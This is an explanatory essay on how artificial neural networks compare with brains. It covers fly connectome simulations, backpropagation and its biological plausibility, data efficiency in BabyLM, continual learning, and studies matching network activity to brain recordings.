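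Learning changes the strengths of connections between neurons. The model that reproduced the worm's behaviour in a T-maze did so by strengthening a single existing connection, so a map of which neurons connect would be the same before and after. Such a map also doesn't show how a neuron responds to its inputs, including how quickly its charge leaks away or whether its dendrites produce their own spikes.

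Chemicals called neuromodulators are another difficulty. They act more slowly than ordinary signals and spread widely, so they can change how whole groups of neurons behave for seconds or minutes without changing the wiring. Quanta Magazine cites research in which molecules released from different branches of the same cell affected whether a mouse ran or stopped. The neurobiologist Mac Shine said you would have "no idea where to put that in a neural network".

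### Simple units on a fly's wiring

Two studies of fruit flies, both published in *Nature* in 2024, got better results from connectome-based simulations than all these omissions might suggest. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. They used integrate-and-fire neurons, the type that Beniaguev and colleagues had imitated with one hidden unit. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two cells, and determined whether it excited or inhibited by predicting which chemical the first cell releases.

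Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar or water and noted which others became active. This correctly identified neurons that respond to those tastes in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would drive the feeding muscles, and the team tested this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. When the team activated the simulated neurons that sense touch on the antennae, activity spread to the circuit flies use to groom their antennae.

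These results are strong evidence that wiring reveals a lot about what a circuit does, even when the model of each cell is crude. But they only address which neurons a signal reaches, which is a fairly easy question. Synapse counts may be accurate enough to answer it, because an error in the strength of one connection seldom sends the signal to a different part of the brain. The model doesn't include learning or hunger, so it can't explain why a hungry fly accepts food that a well-fed one ignores.

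Janne Lappalainen and colleagues dealt differently with the missing connection strengths in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They treated the properties of the neurons and synapses as unknown, and found values for them by training the network to detect motion in video. The activity of the simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies. The wiring was built in, but the match in activity came from learning to detect motion, because the network had not been trained on those measurements.

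This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model because biologists already knew that the circuit detects motion. For most of a brain, nobody can state the task so precisely. The team also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, because fewer combinations of connection strengths would then do the job equally well.

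Companies have gone further and claimed to have "uploaded" a fly. The word suggests a copy of a particular animal, including what it has learned, which neither of these studies attempted. A simulated fly that walks and feeds on a screen would not prove the claim, because a separate program might be controlling its legs. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the behaviour disappears, then compare the intact simulation with real flies in situations its makers had not used to adjust it.

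### Which details matter for which functions

Real neurons are hard to imitate, yet very simple artificial neurons were enough to predict much of what happens in a fly's feeding circuit. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, suggests that both findings can hold because how simple a neuron appears depends on how finely one observes it, just as the measured length of a coast depends on the length of the ruler.

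Dehghani illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that has six inputs, three on each of two branches. It has a 6 per cent chance of firing at rest, 46 per cent if all three inputs on one branch are active, and 86 per cent if all six are. Two active inputs on a branch have no more effect than none. An observer who sees every input and predicts the output with a weighted sum captures only 55 per cent of the information the inputs provide. The share is 81 per cent for an observer who sees only a summary of each branch, and 99 per cent for one who sees only a single summary of the whole cell. The neuron is the same in each case, but the summaries leave out most of its complexity and some of the information.

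Dehghani applies this to a recent analysis of recordings, in which simple, direct dependencies on a few other neurons accounted for more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty about a neuron's output in mice and 62 per cent in *C. elegans*. These figures justify treating neurons as simple when predicting the activity of a population, but they don't show that the cells are simple.

Which biological details matter depends on the function being modelled. To predict where a taste signal goes in a fly's brain, researchers needed the wiring and a good guess at which connections excite and which inhibit. To model motion detection, they also needed suitable connection strengths, which they could find by training. Exactly when a pyramidal neuron fires depends heavily on its dendrites and NMDA receptors. How behaviour changes with hunger or experience depends on neuromodulators and on changes at synapses,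 which a fixed wiring map does not contain.

None of these studies measured broad competence, so they cannot show which details intelligence requires, but they make it unlikely that it requires all of them. Yudkowsky was right that a unit works very differently from a neuron, but a model of the fly's feeding circuit that replaced every cell with something nearly as simple as a unit could still predict which neurons matter. Still, more complicated units might make better use of a limited number of adjustable weights. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) found in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* that when this number was fixed, units of intermediate complexity did best.

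## How artificial and biological learning differ

A network gets almost all of its abilities from training, so how it learns may matter more than how closely its units resemble neurons. For decades, the usual training method, backpropagation, seemed impossible for a brain to carry out.

### Backpropagation with numbers

The single unit in the earlier example was easy to train because its output was the answer. In a network with several layers, most units affect the answer only through other units, so the training program has to work out how much each one contributed to the error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

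Suppose an input of 2 goes to two units, A and B, which send their outputs to a third unit that gives the answer. None of the units has a bias. The weights from the input are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.5. The weights from A and B to the third unit are 0.6 and −0.4, so the answer is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the right answer is 0.9, the squared error is 0.25.

Backpropagation starts at the answer and works towards the input. The slope of the error with respect to the answer is 2 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −1, so the answer should go up. Multiplying this slope by what A and B sent gives slopes of −1 and −0.5 for the last two weights. To find A's share of the error, the program multiplies −1 by 0.6, the weight from A to the answer, and gets −0.6. B's share is −1 × −0.4 = 0.4, so B should become less active. Multiplying each share by the input of 2 gives the slopes for the first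 two weights.

| Connection | Old weight | Slope of the error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.62 |
| Input to B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| A to answer | 0.6 | −1 | 0.7 |
| B to answer | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.35 |

Each new weight is the old one minus a tenth of its slope. The network now outputs 0.749, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.023.

In a deeper network, the program repeats the backward step for every layer, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights. The program could instead change the weights slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network after each change to measure the change in error, but a network with a billion weights would then need a billion runs for every training step.

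### Why it looked impossible in a brain

The neuroscientist Francis Crick argued in *Nature* in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation. If the error had to return along the same axon that carries a neuron's spikes, information would need to travel quickly backward along it, which Crick thought very unlikely.

Separate neurons could carry the error back, but their connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones. A's share of the error depended on the weight of 0.6 from A to the answer, so a return connection to A would also need a strength of 0.6, and would have to change to 0.7 when the forward one did. The two synapses are on different cells, and there is no obvious way for either to detect the other's strength. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, Zipser and Rumelhart suggested changing both connections by the same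 amount at every step. But this gives the correct result only if the two start out equal.

Timing is another difficulty. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* points out that backpropagation produces an answer in one phase and learns in another, and that the network must store its activity from the first phase for the second. In the example, the program still needed the input of 2 when the error came back. A brain receives new input all the time, and it isn't clear where a neuron would store the old input.

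### Learning without mirrored connections

The return connections do not have to match the forward ones exactly. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) reports that networks still learned when the error was sent back through random weights. This method is called feedback alignment.

Suppose the return weights in the example are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, instead of 0.6 and −0.4. A's share of the error is then −0.3, which has the right sign but is too small. B's share is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. With the same step size, the answer still rises to 0.58 and the error falls to about 0.10, though this is less progress than backpropagation made.

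The random signals become more useful as training continues. B's signal has the wrong sign, so it makes B more active when the answer is too low. The training program also raises the weight from any unit that is active when the answer is too low, so B's weight of −0.4 moves towards zero. If the weight became positive, B's signal would have the right sign. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, the forward weights in shallow networks gradually align with the random ones in this way, and the network ends up computing approximately what backpropagation would. But the method works less well in deeper networks.

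In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested more broadly that feedback pushes the activity of neurons towards values that would have produced a better result. A synapse could then learn from how the feedback changes its own neuron's activity, without a separate error signal. Researchers have since modelled how real circuits might do this. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* learns continuously, with no separate phases. In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), feedback to the dendrites drives changes at synapses, and the simulated circuit learns to recognise complex images. Such models make it hard to argue that brains could not do anything like backpropagation, but they can't show that brains actually do it.

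Other researchers think the brain learns on a different principle from backpropagation. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the units' activity changes as a result. Song, Millidge and colleagues propose the opposite order, which they call prospective configuration, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024). The network first settles into the pattern of activity that learning should produce, and then the weights change to make that pattern permanent.

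Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. An ear injury then stops it hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear's expectation of smelling salmon would weaken too, even though it could still smell them. Under prospective configuration, other connections would adjust at the same time and preserve the expectation of salmon. Song and colleagues argue that this method learns more efficiently than backpropagation in many of the situations that animals face. If they are right, the brain's method may have advantages that an imitation of backpropagation would lack.

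### Error signals in the dendrites of mice

Most of these theories require feedback that differs from one neuron to the next. The brain certainly has feedback that many neurons share, since chemicals such as dopamine reach large groups of them at once. Mark Harnett, who studies dendrites at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the university that learning from these chemicals alone is inefficient because all the neurons get essentially the same signal.

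More specific signals are hard to find because scientists seldom know which neurons should become more active for an animal to do better. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by designing the task themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex of each of six mice. A striped pattern on a screen turned according to the difference between the groups' activity, and the mouse received a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. The researchers therefore knew which group's activity helped the mouse reach the target and which group's hindered it. According to MIT, the mice learned the task within a week.

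The team recorded activity near each cell body and further out along the dendrite. When both sites were active together, the team measured whether the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than usual for that level of response at the cell body. As the pattern turned towards the target, dendrites in the helpful group responded more strongly than usual and those in the harmful group more weakly. When it turned away, the effects reversed. A single signal to all the neurons would have affected both groups alike.

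All six mice showed this pattern. When the researchers used light to activate neurons that inhibit the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

The results from Francioni and colleagues are good evidence that neurons in one part of the cortex receive feedback suited to their role in a task. They are weaker evidence that the brain uses backpropagation, because many other learning methods also give each unit its own signal. The signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation sends back the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also acknowledge that the source of the signals is unknown, and that the signals might affect what a neuron does at that moment without changing its synapses. Inhibiting the dendrites could have disrupted learning by interfering with something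 else they do.

*Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025), a conference abstract, instead suggests that dendritic activity may mark important moments without indicating whether a given neuron should be more or less active. The brain would then need a second step to assign credit to individual neurons. To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to trace the signals to changes at particular synapses.

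### A child's words and a language model's

Whatever method the brain uses, children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which they round up to 100 million. The website of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about this amount, compares the figure with the 1.4 trillion words used for Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind announced in 2022:

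1,400,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 14,000

Chinchilla's figure counts word fragments. English text has about four fragments for every three words, so the model was trained on closer to 10,500 words for each word a child has heard. Later models have used more text. Meta said it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments, or roughly 110,000 words for each word a child has heard. Companies now rarely publish how much text they use to train their leading models.

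Comparing a large language model with a child is unfair to both. The model learns about law, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can match, but a child can ask questions and can see and handle the things people talk about. BabyLM makes the comparison fairer by training networks on roughly as many words as a child encounters and testing mainly their grasp of language.

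Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million, and treats about 90 per cent as human level. On this test, networks trained on a child's amount of text come fairly close to people, and a tenth of that text is enough for most of their improvement over guessing.

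These models do worse on rarer constructions. In one study that Bazin and colleagues review, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of constructions that linguists often cite as evidence that children need some inborn knowledge of grammar. It did barely better than guessing on how to form questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Most of the models also had the advantage of going through their training text between three and ten times.

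Bazin and colleagues found that training language models on speech to children instead of Wikipedia made no consistent difference. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways, but the tests might be too insensitive to show what children gain from being spoken to.

Progress since 2023 has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word category beat the 2024 winning method, which scored 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry. In the 10-million-word category, the best new entry was a point ahead.

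Networks trained on about as many words as a young child hears learn a good deal of grammar but almost nothing measurable about how objects behave. Among the ten models compared in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, ran from 67 to 73 per cent. Scores on a test of everyday physical knowledge ran from 36 to 41, when guessing would give 37.5. The paper reports that its own system led the 10-million-word category of the 2026 competition on 8 September, with an overall score of 42.25 against 41.80 for the best model from any other team. These totals average nine unlike measures, so they are less informative than the separate results.

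Text may be a poor source of the second kind of knowledge. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera, which one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to associate what the child saw with the words people were saying. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

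The recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, so the network learned these words from very little experience. But it learned only a few dozen words for visible things and did not learn to hold a conversation, and the researchers had already transcribed the speech for it. The result is evidence that a network can learn some first words without inborn knowledge of language, but not that more of the same recordings would teach it the rest of what a two-year-old knows.

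### What evolution contributed

A neural network usually starts with random connections, whereas a child is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Training a network on trillions of words may therefore replace some of what evolution provides, as well as what a child learns. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this comparison in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution. He pointed out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned to do so from experience.

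The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also thinks that much of what animals do is inborn. But in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, he pointed out how little information the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so each holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 6 billion. To record the brain's wiring, the genome would have to specify which neuron each connection leads to. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so 100 trillion connections would take 3.6 million billion bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, not counting the strengths of the connections.

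The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify every connection. The worm's 5,000 or so synapses would need only about 40,000 bits, and its genome holds some 200 million. Zador concluded that for a brain like ours, the genome must instead contain rules for growing the wiring, such as which types of cell connect to which. A short rule can determine many connections if the growing brain applies it repeatedly, much as a convolutional network reuses a few weights across a whole image.

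Zador's calculation limits how much information people can inherit, so they do not inherit anything like a finished set of trained weights. But a small amount of information can still be very useful. The program that defines a transformer and its training is tiny compared with the trained weights, yet a better program can greatly reduce the data a network needs. Evolution might likewise have given people a compact and very good way of learning.

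Ilya Sutskever replied differently to the evolutionary argument when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He accepted that evolution might explain why people see and move so well. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and that people still learn them more reliably, and from fewer examples, than networks do. He inferred that people have a better general method of learning.

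This counts against the idea that we inherit knowledge of those particular subjects, but less strongly against the idea that we inherit abilities that help with them. Mathematics uses language, memory and a sense of space, which evolution had a long time to develop.

### Learning throughout life

Children keep learning while they use what they know, whereas a neural network's weights usually change only during training and stay fixed while people use it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether ordinary training would still work if it never stopped.

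A neural network can lose old skills when it learns new ones, because it uses the same weights for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Dohare and colleagues studied a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. They gave networks long sequences of tasks, some of which involved telling apart two categories of photograph. The networks learned well at first, but eventually did no better than a shallow network.

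One reason networks lose the ability to learn is that some units stop responding. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its weighted inputs is negative, and that sum becomes negative for every example. Small changes to the unit's weights then have no effect on its output, so the slopes are all zero and backpropagation leaves the weights unchanged. Dohare and colleagues found that networks could keep learning if the training program continually gave new random weights to a small share of the least useful units.

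A language model can use new information without any change in its weights if the information is in the text it is given. It cannot use that information in a later conversation unless the text includes it again, so developers often have a program save notes and add the relevant ones to the text. Even the ability to use information in the text seems to depend on a great deal of training. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind it appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion word fragments, far more than a child hears.

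Other attempts change the weights but try to limit forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts by adjusting only the small set of weights most specific to those facts. Its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they adjusted all the weights. Yang and colleagues trained their BabyLM model on harder examples while training it to keep its previous predictions on ordinary ones. In separate experiments they found that a network could regain its score on familiar items without being able to apply the same skill to new ones. A test that uses only familiar items may therefore underestimate how much a network has forgotten.

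### Three views from late 2025

Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. He thinks language models learn in a fundamentally different way from animals. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world if they act. In his view, animals learn from the consequences of what they do, never from a set of correct answers, and a squirrel is a better guide to intelligence than a language model. He wanted systems with no separate training phase.

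Karpathy agreed that language models need to be able to keep learning, and thought it would take about ten years to fix this and their other weaknesses. But he was wary of using animals as a guide, because evolution produced their brains and nobody is running evolution to build an AI. He compared language models to ghosts because they come from imitating what people have written. Sutskever was mainly concerned that networks generalise poorly. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher marking every action right or wrong. He also suggested that neurons might do more computation than people assume, which would mean that his 2010 comparison between units and neurons had overrated units.

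All three thought networks lacked something that people or animals have, but they disagreed about how much biology should guide the search for it. Their opinions are informed guesses. None of them had an experiment in which a network learned the way an animal does and gained the missing ability as a result.

### What a difference in learning can show

Networks trained by backpropagation already write fluent text and working programs, so those tasks don't require whatever is special about the way the brain learns. This would be true even if neuroscientists showed that the cortex uses nothing like backpropagation.

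The abilities that networks lack are harder to interpret. The child who learns from 100 million words differs from a language model in its learning method, but also in its inherited wiring, its senses and its freedom to explore. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could account for the gap, and comparing the two can't show which.

A child's brain also has far more connections than a large language model. Hinton pointed out in 2023 that such a model had perhaps a trillion at most, about a hundredth of the brain's number, yet held much more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might therefore be the better learning method, because it packs a great deal of knowledge into relatively few connections. On this view, the brain's method suits a learner with many connections and little time to gather examples, and might not improve a network that can be trained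 on the whole internet.

Feedback alignment removes one of backpropagation's least biologically plausible features, but deep networks learn less well with it. Prospective configuration, another more biological method, may do better than backpropagation on some tasks. So we can't judge from a method's likeness to the brain whether it will learn from less data. Networks can also gain a missing ability without replacing backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues restored the capacity to keep learning by also resetting units at random.

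Finding backpropagation in the cortex would also give little reason to expect neural networks to become intelligent. Francioni and colleagues found their error signals in mice, and a way of learning that mice and people share can't explain why people are more intelligent, just as having neurons can't explain why we are more intelligent than earthworms.

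## Whether trained networks come to work like brains

A network and a brain that learn by different methods could still end up solving a problem in the same way. To find out whether this happens, neuroscientists compare the activity inside trained networks with brain recordings from animals and people. They are looking for resemblances that arise through learning, which could be as informative about a network as the mice's curled tails were about meperidine.

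### Predicting neurons from units

The units in a network don't correspond in any obvious way to an animal's neurons. So researchers show the same pictures to the network and the animal, then try to predict each neuron's response using a linear map, which is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

Suppose a neuron fires 12 times a second when a monkey sees a face and 4 times a second when it sees a car. Two units in a network output 1 and 0 for the face, and 0 and 1 for the car. A weighted sum of these outputs, with weights of 12 and 4, reproduces the neuron's responses exactly, but two adjustable weights could have fitted any two responses. Researchers therefore test the weights on pictures they did not use to choose them. If the units output 0.5 and 0.25 for a dog, the weighted sum predicts 6 + 1 = 7 spikes a second, which the researchers can check against the recording. Over many new pictures,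 they calculate how much of the variation in the neuron's responses the weighted sum predicts. They exclude the variation between responses to the same picture, because no model could predict it, and call the rest the "explainable" variance.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues used this method on two macaques. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images of faces, cars, chairs and other things. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The team then gave the same images to thousands of convolutional networks. Networks that were better at naming an object's category also tended to be better at predicting the responses of IT neurons.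 The correlation was 0.55 among randomly generated networks and 0.78 among networks that a search program had tuned for recognition.

The team next built a more accurate network with four layers, which recognised the objects about as well as a simple classifier working from the IT recordings. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer was the best match for V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The team used the recordings only to fit the final weighted sums, not to build the network.

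Two systems that sort pictures into the same categories might match for that reason alone. Yamins and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical model that knew every object's category and nothing else. It predicted activity in IT less well than the network did, and explained almost none of the activity in V4. So the network and the monkeys had something in common in how they get from a picture to a category, as well as in the category itself. But every network in the study was convolutional, with the layered design that engineers took from the visual cortex. The team concluded that neither this design nor good performance was enough on its own to produce the match, so the resemblance was partly built in.

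### From monkeys' vision to human language

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models. They used brain scans of people reading short passages or listening to stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of people reading sentences. The best model overall was the largest version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It scored close to 100 per cent on passages and sentences, and 32 per cent on stories.

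On the passages, a model can score 100 per cent while accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. The score is the correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings, divided by the highest correlation that such unreliable recordings would allow. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 0.32 for the passages, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation (0.32² is about 0.10). The score treats the rest as noise. If some of the rest is language processing that the estimate missed, the score is too high.

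Models that predicted the next word better also tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is tuned to predict what comes next. They also found that untrained networks with random weights scored well above chance. They attributed this to the networks' design, but it also means that a network can get part of the score without being able to use language.

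### Why competence might lead to resemblance

The philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins have proposed what they call the contravariance principle as a general explanation for such matches. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both do it well are more likely to do it in similar ways. For example, many shapes, such as barrels and coins, will roll down a slope in one direction, but far fewer will roll equally well in every direction.

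*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a version of this idea in which the difficulty comes from having to do many tasks at once, since fewer internal representations work for all of them. Another possible cause it describes is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. If several solutions would work but only one is simple, different networks may all arrive at that one.

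In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both come from the same world, so networks that learn enough from either photographs or text should end up with similar models of it. To measure this, they used captioned photographs and checked whether the photographs that a vision network represents as similar have captions that a language model also represents as similar. The match with vision networks was closer for more capable language models. If brains model the same reality, networks should also come to resemble brains as they improve.

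Researchers disagree about how much converges. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) cites a finding that agreement between networks on nearest neighbours persists but agreement on the overall arrangement largely disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports instead that some of the overall structure converges too, but that convergence weakens at every scale as the test for matching distances becomes stricter. For example, two networks might both place a cat nearer to a dog than to a lorry, but differ in how much nearer. Such networks are much less alike than the phrase "a shared model of reality" suggests.

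The argument also doesn't specify how few solutions a hard task has. Brains have to run on little energy and react within a fraction of a second, and networks in a data centre don't have to, so the best solution for one might be poor for the other.

Even if the argument is right, it runs in the opposite direction to the original claim. Cao, Yamins and Huh reason that a network which becomes competent will come to resemble the brain, whereas Rosenblatt's readers might have reasoned that a network will become competent because it resembles the brain. Yamins and colleagues tuned some networks for recognition and others directly for predicting IT neurons. The best networks tuned for recognition predicted the neurons just as well as those tuned to predict them, but the networks tuned to predict neurons were worse at recognition. Yamins and colleagues point out that a perfect match to IT would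 have guaranteed good recognition, because IT itself supports it. None of the networks came close to a perfect match.

### Better vision networks that match the brain less well

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), by Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues, found that among recent vision networks, those that sorted photographs more accurately were worse at predicting IT neurons. If hard tasks push networks towards the brain's solution, networks built since 2014 should predict IT better than earlier ones, because they are much more accurate. The team also had recordings that showed which parts of an image the neurons responded to, and the most accurate networks relied on different parts. The title of a follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), states the wider conclusion.

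The rise that Yamins and colleagues saw and the later fall can both be real. A network that can hardly tell a face from a chair has to learn things that any good visual system needs, and learning them makes it more like IT. After that, further gains on a photograph benchmark may come from details that monkeys ignore, such as the background where a certain breed of dog usually appears.

Linsley and colleagues also showed that the decline is avoidable. When they trained networks to use the parts of images that people find informative, higher accuracy no longer came with a worse match to IT. A defender of convergence could say that sorting photographs was too narrow a task, and that a network which also had to reach for objects and walk around them would have fewer possible solutions. That is a fair reply, but it makes the principle harder to test, because a supporter can explain any mismatch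 by saying the task was not hard enough. Whatever its cause, the decline is also a problem for anyone who wants to forecast ability from resemblance to the brain, because a closer match went with lower accuracy within this group of networks.

### What a prediction score can hide

A network can predict a neuron's responses without using the information that the neuron uses. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur appear together. A network that identifies cats by their fur can therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to their outline, even for new photographs, because the two features appear together there too. Networks trained on photographs do often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Many classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's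 skin as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and that networks explained almost none of the results of such experiments.

Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses about vision, rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a network that relies on texture is one failed hypothesis, and researchers can learn from its failure what to change. Golan and colleagues thus defend networks as a tool for studying the brain, but concede that a high score on photographs doesn't show that a particular network sees as people do.

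The scores also differ little from one network to another. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared a range of designs with recordings from the human visual system and found that, after training and fitting, all of them predicted the recordings from each region equally well. The networks all had several layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image, and this shared structure seemed to matter more than their differences.

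In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used and found simpler explanations for much of the language result. One problem was how earlier studies had chosen their test sentences. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If the test sentences are mixed in with the sentences used for fitting, a model can do well just by using information about which sentences were close together in time. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only this information, and it predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

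They then kept neighbouring sentences together to prevent this trick. The scores of untrained networks then reflected only each sentence's length and position in the passage. For trained networks, length, position and the meanings of the individual words accounted for most of the score. Only a little came from what a transformer adds to a list of word meanings, such as working out how the words in a sentence fit together.

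*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) concludes that the match between language models and brains is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared mechanisms. Transformers predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match arose because both models and brains predict words, we would expect the best-matching layers to stand out on measures of prediction. But surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, did not reproduce the way the match varied across layers. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* likewise argues that language models fit brain data because they discover many useful features of language, not because the brain has the same objective.

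*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match depends on learning human language. If so, the scores can't come merely from having thousands of numbers to combine, because networks trained on other data have those too. But this doesn't answer Feghhi and colleagues, because word meanings are also specific to human language.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin objected to how researchers infer that a network works like the brain. Researchers reason that a network which works like the brain would predict the brain's activity, observe that a particular network does predict it, and conclude that this network works like the brain. This is a logical fallacy, because a different mechanism could have produced the same prediction. For example, a sundial and a quartz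 watch agree closely through a sunny day, although they work by different mechanisms.

The objection shows that the match cannot prove a shared mechanism, but the match can still be evidence of one. That evidence is weaker the more often such a match would occur without a shared mechanism. Any two working clocks agree, for example, so their agreement is not evidence that they work the same way inside. Feghhi and colleagues weakened the language result more than the objection could alone, because they showed that much of the match occurs in models with hardly any mechanism to share.

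### Grid cells in eleven thousand networks

Researchers can also check whether a network develops a specific pattern found in the brain, instead of adding up predictions over thousands of responses. Grid cells are a good candidate because each one fires at places that form a distinctive, regular grid. Several groups trained networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements, and found units that fired in grids. This looked like a clear case of a task forcing networks to develop the same solution as the brain.

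Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested that interpretation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most of the networks learned to keep track of their position, but grids appeared mainly under specific design choices. One important choice was how the network had to report its position. Grids tended to appear when it used simulated place cells that were excited at the centre of a region and suppressed in a ring around it. Networks that reported their position in other ways usually learned the task without grids.

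Earlier researchers did not build grids into their networks, so the resemblance was in a sense learned. But they knew what they were looking for and could adjust the settings until it appeared. Anyone who saw only the published successes would have greatly overestimated how reliably path integration leads to grids.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, is more favourable. It argues that a network that has to both represent position efficiently and path-integrate will develop grid cells, and that several kinds of model now show this. It adds that the demand for efficiency alone produces hexagonal grids, while path integration makes the grids line up with one another, as they do in the brain. But it acknowledges that none of the models it discusses has been shown to update its position using cells that combine a grid with the direction of movement,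 as older, hand-built models of the circuit do.

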